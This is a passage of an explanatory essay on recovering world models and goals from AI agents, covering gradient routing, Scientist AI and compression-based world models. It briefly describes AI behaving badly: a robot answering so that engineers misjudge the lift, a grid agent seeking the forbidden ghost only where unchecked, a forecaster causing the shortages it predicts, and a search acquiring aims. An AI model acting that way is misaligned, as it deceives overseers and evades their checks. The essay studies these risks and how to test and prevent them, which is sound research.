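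The extension to unobservable states is surprising because it covers even a robot whose camera shows the same grey picture everywhere. Cifuentes explains that these goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually return to the lift and press the button as often as required. The blind robot needs to reason only about its first action, when it has to know which option is likelier, and it might achieve the goal without noticing. If the engineers defined goals by what the robot observes, a blind robot could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the lift. The result might also fail if the robot were penalised for taking too long.

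This explanation applies to the original theorem too. To be good at an either-or goal, an agent needs to know roughly whether P is above or below *k* divided by the number of attempts, so the goal is close to a direct question about P. The proof that a good agent must contain the answer is sound, but it relies mostly on the assumption that the agent is good at such goals. Cifuentes weakens this assumption by using goals with only two sequences. For example, a robot might have to choose between the lift opening three times in a row and the lift failing once. If a perfect robot chooses the first, then P³ is at least 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68.

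### Information without a module

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the test. The lift's probability of 0.7 wouldn't appear anywhere in the table, and a reader could find it only by looking for the value of *k* at which the entries change from "flash" to "beep". Nobody could remove the world model from such a table and leave the rest intact.

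But the procedure gives the engineers their own transition model without cutting anything out of the robot. The model contains neither the robot's habits nor its ranking of destinations, and the engineers could use it with any planner. If the assumptions hold, this is the cleanest separation of a world model from everything else in the cases so far.

One assumption is that the engineers already have the right list of states. They have to name states such as the lift and the corridor in the goals, and the procedure only estimates the probabilities of moving between them. It would never discover that the robot also tracks which nurse is on duty. The probes on Othello-GPT had the same limitation, since researchers had to decide what to look for.

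A more serious assumption is that the robot pursues whatever goal the engineers give it. The maze-solving mouse had no input for goals, so nobody could offer it this choice. Suppose the hospital robot accepts goals but flashes its light first out of habit. It would never switch, and the procedure would give an estimate of 95% for the lift opening. A robot that wanted its engineers to think the lift was broken could beep every time and produce an estimate near zero. The limit on the failure rate rules out both robots, but the engineers would need to know the true odds for at least some transitions to check that a robot meets it.

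Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents with false beliefs. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, and the same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Here too, a habit or a hidden aim could be mistaken for a belief.

They argue that their approach avoids a circularity in interpretability research. They say that an agent that responds sensibly when researchers edit its internal state must already have a causal model of its environment, so assuming that it will respond sensibly assumes that it has such a model. But the Othello and taxi researchers tested this rather than assuming it. They made the edits and counted how often the behaviour changed as predicted, and found that it did not in the smallest Othello network.

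### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent is bad at a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would be good. Someone who assumed the agent was competent could therefore infer the wrong world model, and the same problem arises when inferring goals.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and its environment. It usually assumes that the agent behaves optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. Richens and colleagues present it as a counterpart to their own procedure, which recovers the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal.

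Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because they have people in mind, who make systematic mistakes. They assume the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of what the agent would do in every state. They describe the agent as a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a planner and a reward that together produce the known policy.

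Any reward will do if the planner is strange enough. Here are three explanations of a robot that always takes its parcels to the pharmacy:

| Planner | Reward | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| always picks the best action | 1 for reaching the pharmacy | goes to the pharmacy |
| always picks the worst action | −1 for reaching the pharmacy | goes to the pharmacy |
| follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards | none | goes to the pharmacy |

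Watching the robot in other hospitals would not help, because a perverse planner with the reward reversed makes the same choices in every hospital as a good planner with the original reward. A fixed rule can also produce those choices in every hospital. Behaviour in enough different environments does narrow down the reward if the agent is known to be optimal.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and they prove that this doesn't help. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to become a program for the policy. From the policy, a few more lines produce a degenerate pair, such as the fixed rule with no reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever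 action the policy takes in each state, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair of all. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't tell a reward from its opposite. (The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. One could design a language in which the right answer was a single character, but only by knowing the answer.)

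They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods. A reasonable description of a person would have to include how strong this bias is for chocolate and for wine, and people disagree about which choices count as mistakes. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for some machines. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be that it searches for checkmate, so the sensible pair would also be among the simplest. But a pair in which the program aims to lose and searches very badly would be about as simple, so simplicity alone could not rule it out.

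Choosing the wrong reward could do great harm. An assistant that inferred the reversed reward and pursued it competently would keep every parcel away from the pharmacy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, if the true reward could be anything, no policy is safe, because every policy's loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward.

This doesn't contradict the theorem on general agents, because Richens and colleagues set the goal themselves and assume that the agent pursues it well. Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume that the goal is known or that the agent pursues it well. If the robot tried to fail at each either-or goal, it would beep when it should flash, and the procedure would return a badly wrong transition model.

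### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour is similarly ambiguous if the observer knows neither its beliefs nor its values. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the lift is working. It can send a parcel up in the lift (act A) or leave it in the ward's emergency cupboard (act B). Act B helps only if the lift is broken. A rational robot picks the act with the higher expected value. Two engineers explain its choice differently.

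| | Lift works | Lift broken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First engineer:** probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| value of A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| value of B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Second engineer:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| value of A | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| value of B | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The second engineer replaced the probabilities *p* = (0.8, 0.2) with *q* = (0.5, 0.5) and multiplied each value by *p*/*q*, which is 1.6 when the lift works and 0.4 when it is broken. This leaves every expected value the same, because

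Σ q · (p/q) · u = Σ p · u.

The first engineer thinks the robot considers a breakdown unlikely but serious. The second thinks it considers a breakdown 50% likely but less serious. If the lift works 80% of the time, the first engineer would see nothing wrong with the robot's beliefs, but the second would try to correct them.

The engineers could not settle the argument by observing more choices of the same kind, because the equation holds for any act. New evidence would not help either. Suppose the robot hears a grinding noise that is nine times as likely if the lift is broken. By Bayes' rule, the first engineer's probabilities become about (0.31, 0.69) and the second's (0.1, 0.9). B is now worth 6.75 times as much as A on both accounts, so both engineers predict that the robot will switch to the cupboard.

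The trick works because the second engineer lets the value of a result depend on the state in which it occurs. Leonard Savage's theorem, the classic method for deriving both beliefs and utilities from choices, rules this out by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Under that assumption, the engineers could let the robot choose between winning a prize if the lift works and entering a lottery with a 70% chance of winning the same prize. If the robot prefers to rely on the lift, it must think the lift has more than a 70% chance of working, and the second engineer is wrong. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues rely on the same assumption, because achieving a goal counts equally whichever option the agent took and whatever happened on the way. The assumption holds only if the robot cares about nothing except the assigned goal.

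### What could break the tie

People routinely infer what others want, and often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share more than a preference for simple explanations. They must also share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, but a few of them might be enough to let us infer the rest from data.

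The usual assumption is that an agent chooses better actions more often, with some random errors. Mazeika and colleagues made a similar assumption when they fitted utilities to language models' choices. This rules out the perverse planner, but it leads observers to mistake habits for values. If the hospital robot turns left at every red door, even where a left turn leads nowhere, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that the robot values something on the left.

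The training reward is also evidence of a system's goal. A robot that earned points for deliveries is more likely to be trying to make deliveries and succeeding than trying to avoid them and failing. But the maze-solving mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese and still often went to the corner, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Looking inside the network can rule out some explanations that behaviour cannot. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the bearing stored in the taxi network's compass, the taxi drove in the new direction, which a fixed rule that ignored the goal would not have done. It is harder to tell a reward from its opposite using internal evidence. Suppose a network gives every option a score and picks the lowest. One engineer could call the score a reward and the planner perverse, while another could call it a cost and the planner sensible, and both descriptions would fit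 the same weights. Either name is harmless while the score stays with its planner. But if someone gave the score to a new planner that picks the highest, the new system would choose the option the original network ranked last.

Researchers could separate beliefs from utilities by looking for an output that depends on a probability but not on how much the outcome matters. If the robot also predicts when parcels will arrive, its prediction should depend on the probability it assigns to the lift working, not on the value it assigns to the outcome. The engineers could then edit the part of the network that seems to represent the chance of a breakdown. If both the predicted arrival time and the choice of route change, that part probably encodes a belief. If only the route changes, it may encode a value, or a probability already multiplied by a value.

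A network trained only to choose might store just these products. It would store 0.8 for the lift and 0.6 for the cupboard but not the numbers multiplied to get them, and neither engineer would be right about what it believes. The Sokoban network's path activations come close to this, because a single number indicates both what the agent will do and how strongly that option competes with the others.

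## Training a system that only models the world

Researchers could train a system that never has to make choices, so that it learns only how the world works, instead of separating a world model from values after training. They have proposed several ways to build such a "pure" world model, but "pure" can refer to three different properties.

A system that only models the world might have no preferences over outcomes, so it would predict whether the hospital robot's parcel will arrive without favouring arrival. It might also have no task-driven omissions, such as the fire exits missing from a map learned from deliveries. Finally, it might represent no agents, covering corridors, lifts and medicines but not nurses with goals. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A perfect simulation of the hospital would have no preferences and no omissions, but it would represent agents.

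### Predicting the next internal state

A transformer can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so ordinary training gives it little reason to keep a compact summary of the situation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues supply a reason by changing the training objective. After each token, the transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers, the state hₜ. A small companion network receives hₜ and the next token, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. The loss has three parts:

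L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_forecast.

L_token is the usual error in predicting the next token. L_state is the distance between the predicted state and the actual one, and L_forecast compares the token probabilities computed from each. For L_state, training treats the actual state as a fixed target, because it could otherwise easily reduce the error by making all states alike. After training, the transformer works without its companion.

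Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and state predictions are both perfect, hₜ is a *belief state*, meaning it contains everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the sequence. The idea behind the proof is that one can start from hₜ and repeatedly draw a token and use it to update the state. This generates the rest of the sequence without consulting the history again, so hₜ must already contain all the relevant information.

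The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state, since a state that stored the whole history would also qualify. The state can also contain goals. For example, a taxi's destination helps predict its remaining moves, so a belief state for a taxi ride has to include the destination.

The researchers tested the method on the random taxi rides through Manhattan, with every network making six passes through the data.

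| Training objective | Next move | Next several moves | Next move and internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new endpoints | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Success in the detour test | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in use | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

The network trained to predict several moves ahead shows much of the same improvement, so the gain may come from predicting further ahead rather than from predicting internal states. The new objective has a clearer advantage on the compression score, but that score partly measures how well a network handles long rides.

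Beckmann and colleagues compared the internals of two smaller taxi networks of equal size, one trained with each objective. Adding next-state prediction raised the accuracy of the street probe from 81.9% to 94.8%. One would expect this improvement, because a street determines which state follows a move. Success in the detour test hardly changed (77.5% and 78.5%). The better transition model also left the goal representation intact, since the goal compass worked equally well in both networks, with median steering errors of 17.3 and 17.6 degrees.

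The companion network is itself a transition model, and it can run almost alone. Teoh and colleagues showed this with a puzzle that requires tracking successive rearrangements of five objects. They trained a two-layer transformer and its companion on 12-step sequences. The transformer failed on longer sequences, as did an ordinary transformer trained on sequences of 36. The companion, which needed the transformer only for its first state, was still more than 95% accurate at 36 steps. This transition model did not have to be extracted from another network. But it works on states in the transformer's own format, so people would still need probes to read its predictions. The puzzle also has no goals that could have become mixed into the model.

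The evidence from language is weaker. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose from 58.82% to 59.21% in the better of two versions, and prediction of ordinary text became slightly worse. The clearest benefit was up to 3.3 times faster generation, because the companion can draft several tokens for the transformer to check. Teoh and colleagues did not study how the objective changes the structure of a language model's representations.

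### Confining what a network learns to one part of it

Another approach accepts that a network will learn unwanted things and tries to decide in advance where they go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let each training example change only chosen parts of a network. They replace a neuron's activation *a* with

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but training treats it as a constant. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the network's output is the same as before. The gradient that passes back through the neuron, however, shrinks by the factor *m*. If *m* is 1, the neuron learns from the example as usual. If *m* is 0, the example cannot change the weights that feed the neuron. The researchers choose *m* for each neuron and each kind of example.

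In the simplest experiment, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw the digits from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other, and penalized large activations. A decoder trained only on the second half could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This split would not have happened by default, because a network trained on just one set of digits can normally redraw the other set too.

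The method also works when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that the word "California" could update only one dimension of the running total that layers share. Afterwards that dimension also corresponded to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this *absorption*. Once one part of the network has a useful feature, the network uses it for related examples too, and training does less to build the same feature elsewhere.

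Their experiment with an agent comes closest to separating goals. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost, and it should go to the diamond. The researchers can tell which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent can tell which squares they can check. When they rewarded every ending except a visible visit to the ghost, the agent learned to avoid the ghost where they could check and to seek out a nearby ghost where they couldn't. The routed agent had a diamond module and a ghost module. A visible visit to either object updated only that object's module and a gate that learned to activate it. With the ghost module switched off, the agent headed for the diamond whether or not anyone could check. At 5% oversight, it did about as well as the other methods did at 30%.

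This separates one goal from another, but not from the world model. Both modules receive the whole grid as input, so each can learn its own way of getting around. Removing the ghost module leaves an agent that seeks diamonds, with no sign of a world model that someone could reuse for another purpose.

Later work on larger models has concentrated on dangerous knowledge. Cloud and colleagues had already routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons at first harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on virology text. Only after a little retraining was the harm greater on virology text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the method less disruptive. On dangerous examples, they compute all the gradients normally and then discard the updates to weights outside the chosen part. On examples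 of knowledge they want the model to keep, they switch the chosen part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The removal was hard to undo, since the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Training took about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less information leaked into the wrong part in larger models.

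Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules to each layer of a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. At every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off modules gave nearly the same result as training a new model without the corresponding text.

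When the researchers labelled only half the data, the modules clearly removed more of a subject than filtering out the labelled text did. With the modules, the model's error on the removed subject was what an ordinary model would reach with 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering, because the filtered model still learned from all the unlabelled text. These figures also show how much a model can predict about a subject from general knowledge alone.

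All of this depends on labels, and values are hard to label. A classifier can recognise text about viruses by its vocabulary, but preferences among outcomes affect any text in which somebody makes a choice, and the same sentence often teaches a model both a fact and a preference. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. They also haven't tested how the modules interact with post-training.

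Researchers could test this on the taxi network, where rides are easy to label. They could blank out the destination in half the rides and let those rides update the shared weights, while rides with a destination update only a module. If routing updates this way can separate a goal from a map, removing the module should remove the goal compass and leave the street probe as accurate as before. Researchers would also have to check that the module had not learned a second map.

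### A scientist that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system that never acquires the unwanted parts, rather than confining them. Their *Scientist AI* would explain and predict events but not pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

A Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It should explain what people write instead of imitating it. For example, if a nurse leaves a note saying the lift is fixed, an imitator learns to produce similar notes, while a Scientist AI would treat the note as an event with several possible causes, including that the lift works or that the nurse is mistaken.

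Such a system could check an agent's plans, for example a proposal by the hospital robot to send an urgent parcel up in the lift.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the parcel is late |
|---|---|---|
| the lift works | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| the nurse is mistaken | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The chance of a late parcel is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089. If the hospital tolerates a risk of up to 5%, the system blocks the plan. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 1% and let the robot go ahead. The hospital sets the 5% limit, so the preference comes from people and is kept out of the predictor.

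Bengio and colleagues also want the system to help scientists and to help build even more capable AI safely. They argue that the design should become safer with more computing power. They reason that its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. They cite evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

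Bengio and colleagues present a research plan and argue for it without equations. Whether people could check the theories is the hardest part to judge in advance. The inference machine might answer as a human observer would, like the human simulator in the example of the guarded diamond. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, as those of human scientists tend to be. If a theory of the vault included a photograph taped over the lens, people could find it without relying on the machine's answer. But the theory would have to use concepts that people recognise, and Ruthenis's 2023 proposal to decipher the world model of a finished AI had the same requirement.

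### A world model written as code

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis gives up on deciphering a network's world model and proposes to produce a readable one directly. He thinks solving the full problem of aligning advanced AI will take too long. A powerful enough world model could supply knowledge that helps in other ways, for example with enhancing human intelligence or interpreting neural networks.

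Ruthenis's method is compression. Suppose a program has to describe a hospital with 100 identical rooms, and each room takes 50 lines to describe. Writing out every room takes 5,000 lines, while defining a room once and then placing each one with a single line takes 150. The shorter program contains the concept of a room, and Ruthenis expects the shortest program for a large and varied body of data to contain a hierarchy of such concepts. He would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python. Writing the description as a neural network would make it much longer, because the program would have to list every weight. If the best description uses concepts that nobody has thought of, the program should still define them in small steps from familiar ones.

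The proposal rests on several assumptions:

- The world divides into parts that people can understand one at a time, each in terms of the parts below it.
- The shortest description follows these divisions.
- A computer can find a good enough description in a reasonable time.

Ruthenis supports all three with the example of human minds, which seem to understand economies and organisms piece by piece. This is some evidence that a partly readable model is possible, but weaker evidence that a fully readable one is, since people can't put much of what they know about faces or balance into words. He thinks a model as readable as our own knowledge would be enough.

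Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. *Abstraction-learning* means inferring a higher-level concept from a set of measurements, such as the concept of a cell from measurements of its molecules. *Truesight* means recognising a known concept when it appears in a new form. *Dataset assembly* means sorting raw data into sets that are all examples of the same thing. It is supposed to resolve a circularity, since learning a concept requires many examples of it, but recognising the examples requires the concept. Ruthenis considers abstraction-learning highly tractable but has not yet formalised truesight. His optimistic estimate of three to five years depends heavily on dataset assembly, for which he has only preliminary ideas.

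Commenters questioned whether Ruthenis's plan is feasible. One cited a theorem by Shane Legg that more capable predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex model can still be easy to navigate. Wikipedia is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet people find what they need in it. This answers the objection, because the theorem concerns total size, not organisation. Another commenter, who works on inferring programs from data, asked what practical algorithm the agenda had that his own field lacked. Ruthenis moved that discussion to private messages.

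Ruthenis plans to share the details only with people he trusts, because a powerful compression method could also help someone build a dangerous agent by supplying the world model for a system trained on rewards. A commenter pointed out that the founders of AI companies would probably have said something similar at the start.

### Which kind of purity each proposal offers

| Proposal | No preferences over outcomes | No task-driven omissions | No agents represented | Evidence |
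|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-latent prediction | not an aim | keeps whatever helps to predict the sequence | no, it keeps the taxi's destination | experiments on taxi rides, puzzles and text |
| Gradient routing | possible if someone can label what teaches values | no, it removes subjects on purpose | not an aim | subject areas up to 5 billion parameters, goals only on a small grid |
| Scientist AI | the main aim | an aim, since it should explain all its data | no, it models agents deliberately | arguments |
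| World model written as code | the main aim | an aim if the data are broad | possible if the data leave agents out | arguments and early theory |

The last row contains a conflict, because a model of a world with people in it cannot leave out agents and still be complete. For example, a lossless description of human writing has to account for the people who wrote it. Ruthenis can leave agents out by restricting the data to physics or biology, but that restriction is itself an omission chosen to suit a task.

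### Agents inside the model

One commenter on Ruthenis's agenda considers this conflict fatal. Much of what happens in the world is intended by some agent, so a good predictor has to model agents, some of which may be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues discussed the same difficulty in 2023 for language models used purely as predictors. The commenter also worries that a clever agent, modeled in enough detail, might work out that it is in a simulation and try to influence whoever reads the results.

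Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent without being one, and they describe training that would let their system predict the behaviour of deceptive agents in this way. Ruthenis adds that a good model would not have to simulate an agent step by step. One can calculate a sine without adding up its infinite series term by term, and often predict the result of a negotiation without imagining every sentence. He also hopes to define agents precisely enough to forbid them in the model. The commenter was not persuaded, because agents are part of nearly everything we observe and removing them could make the model unreliable.

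The networks in earlier sections support both sides to some extent. The taxi network's goal compass shows that training on prediction alone can produce representations of goals. But the compass steers a taxi only because people treat the predicted move as the next move. If they had used the same network to estimate the probability that a ride would turn north, the compass would have contributed to that estimate instead. A system that returns probabilities is safer in this respect than one that continues a text, because predicting what a dangerous agent would write produces text as harmful as the agent's own.

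### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the event it describes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of election predictions that influence the result. This effect can make a forecast inaccurate, but sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish.

Suppose a hospital's AI publishes the probability that a drug will run out by Friday. If the forecast is below 50%, the staff carry on as usual and the drug runs out 10% of the time. If it is higher, they hoard the drug and it runs out 99% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are therefore both correct. Under the usual penalty for probabilistic forecasts, −log of the probability given to what happened, the average penalty is 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. A system that learned from the results of its own published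 forecasts could therefore learn to cause a shortage by announcing one, even if it had no preference about drugs and its training rewarded only accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to have a Scientist AI predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. In this example, the answer is 10%. Bengio and colleagues would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world, so that causing an easily predicted outcome never improves its score. Another copy of the system could block forecasts likely to have unacceptable effects.

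This removes the reward for influencing events, but the forecasts can still influence them. If the system predicts that the drug would run out without its forecast, the staff will order more and the drug will not run out. The warning will have served its purpose, but nobody can check such forecasts simply by waiting until Friday. People would have to test the system on events that its forecasts could not have affected, and trust that it answers the hypothetical question equally well for events they could affect.

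### A search that acquires aims of its own

Finding good theories is hard, and a system that does it well may have to decide which ideas to pursue and which calculations to run. The search might then turn into an agent that seeks resources or easier data. Ruthenis calls strongly optimised systems inherently dangerous and says the process that produces the world model must not develop goals of its own. He is cautiously optimistic that an "inert" model is possible, but does not yet have a method that would guarantee it.

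Bengio and colleagues list more specific safeguards. Besides isolating the objective, they would give the system no persistent memory that could carry a plan from one question to the next. They would also start from a prior, an initial weighting of theories, that favours honest ones without hidden agendas. Their main argument is that the objective has only one best solution, which contains no aims. This establishes what perfect training would produce, but it is less informative about a partly trained network, which could make nearly the right predictions by many different internal procedures.

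Prediction alone can encourage planning. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on solved examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Also training the transformers to predict the next internal state raised the share of new puzzles solved from 33.1% to 54.8%, a gain the researchers attribute to better look-ahead. However, looking ahead to solve a puzzle is far from having goals outside it.

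The drug shortage example suggests a test for the more worrying case. Researchers could train a predictor on simulated hospitals where forecasts have no effect, publish its forecasts in a hospital where they do, and keep asking it what would happen without a forecast. If it still gives 10%, it is answering the question, but if its answer drifts towards 99%, something in it favours a world that is easier to predict.

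### Someone has to choose what to model

Another commenter on Ruthenis's agenda argued that a good world model needs an agent to build it, because there is no end to what one could learn about the world, and only wanting something makes some information more valuable than the rest. In the commenter's example, someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could look for theorems in the patterns of the wrinkles, or study whether a sheep's diet affects its wool. A system without interests would have no reason to study cancer rather than these questions.

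Ruthenis replied that people can supply the interest by choosing the data. A model also doesn't need to draw most of its conclusions until someone needs them, just as people can imagine a triangular light bulb without already having one in mind. If inventing something requires a purpose, the person using the model can provide it. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system can turn its probabilities into good experimental designs without being an agent that seeks discoveries.

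In these replies, the purpose belongs to the users instead of the system, which is enough for a system without preferences. But any finite model will still have omissions that depend on a task, because whoever picks the data also decides what the model will lack. If the hospital's engineers build a model from records of lifts and corridors, it may also lack fire exits. The engineers can, however, check the records before a fire and see that the exits are missing, whereas training with MuZero's loss could leave out the lamp without anyone noticing.
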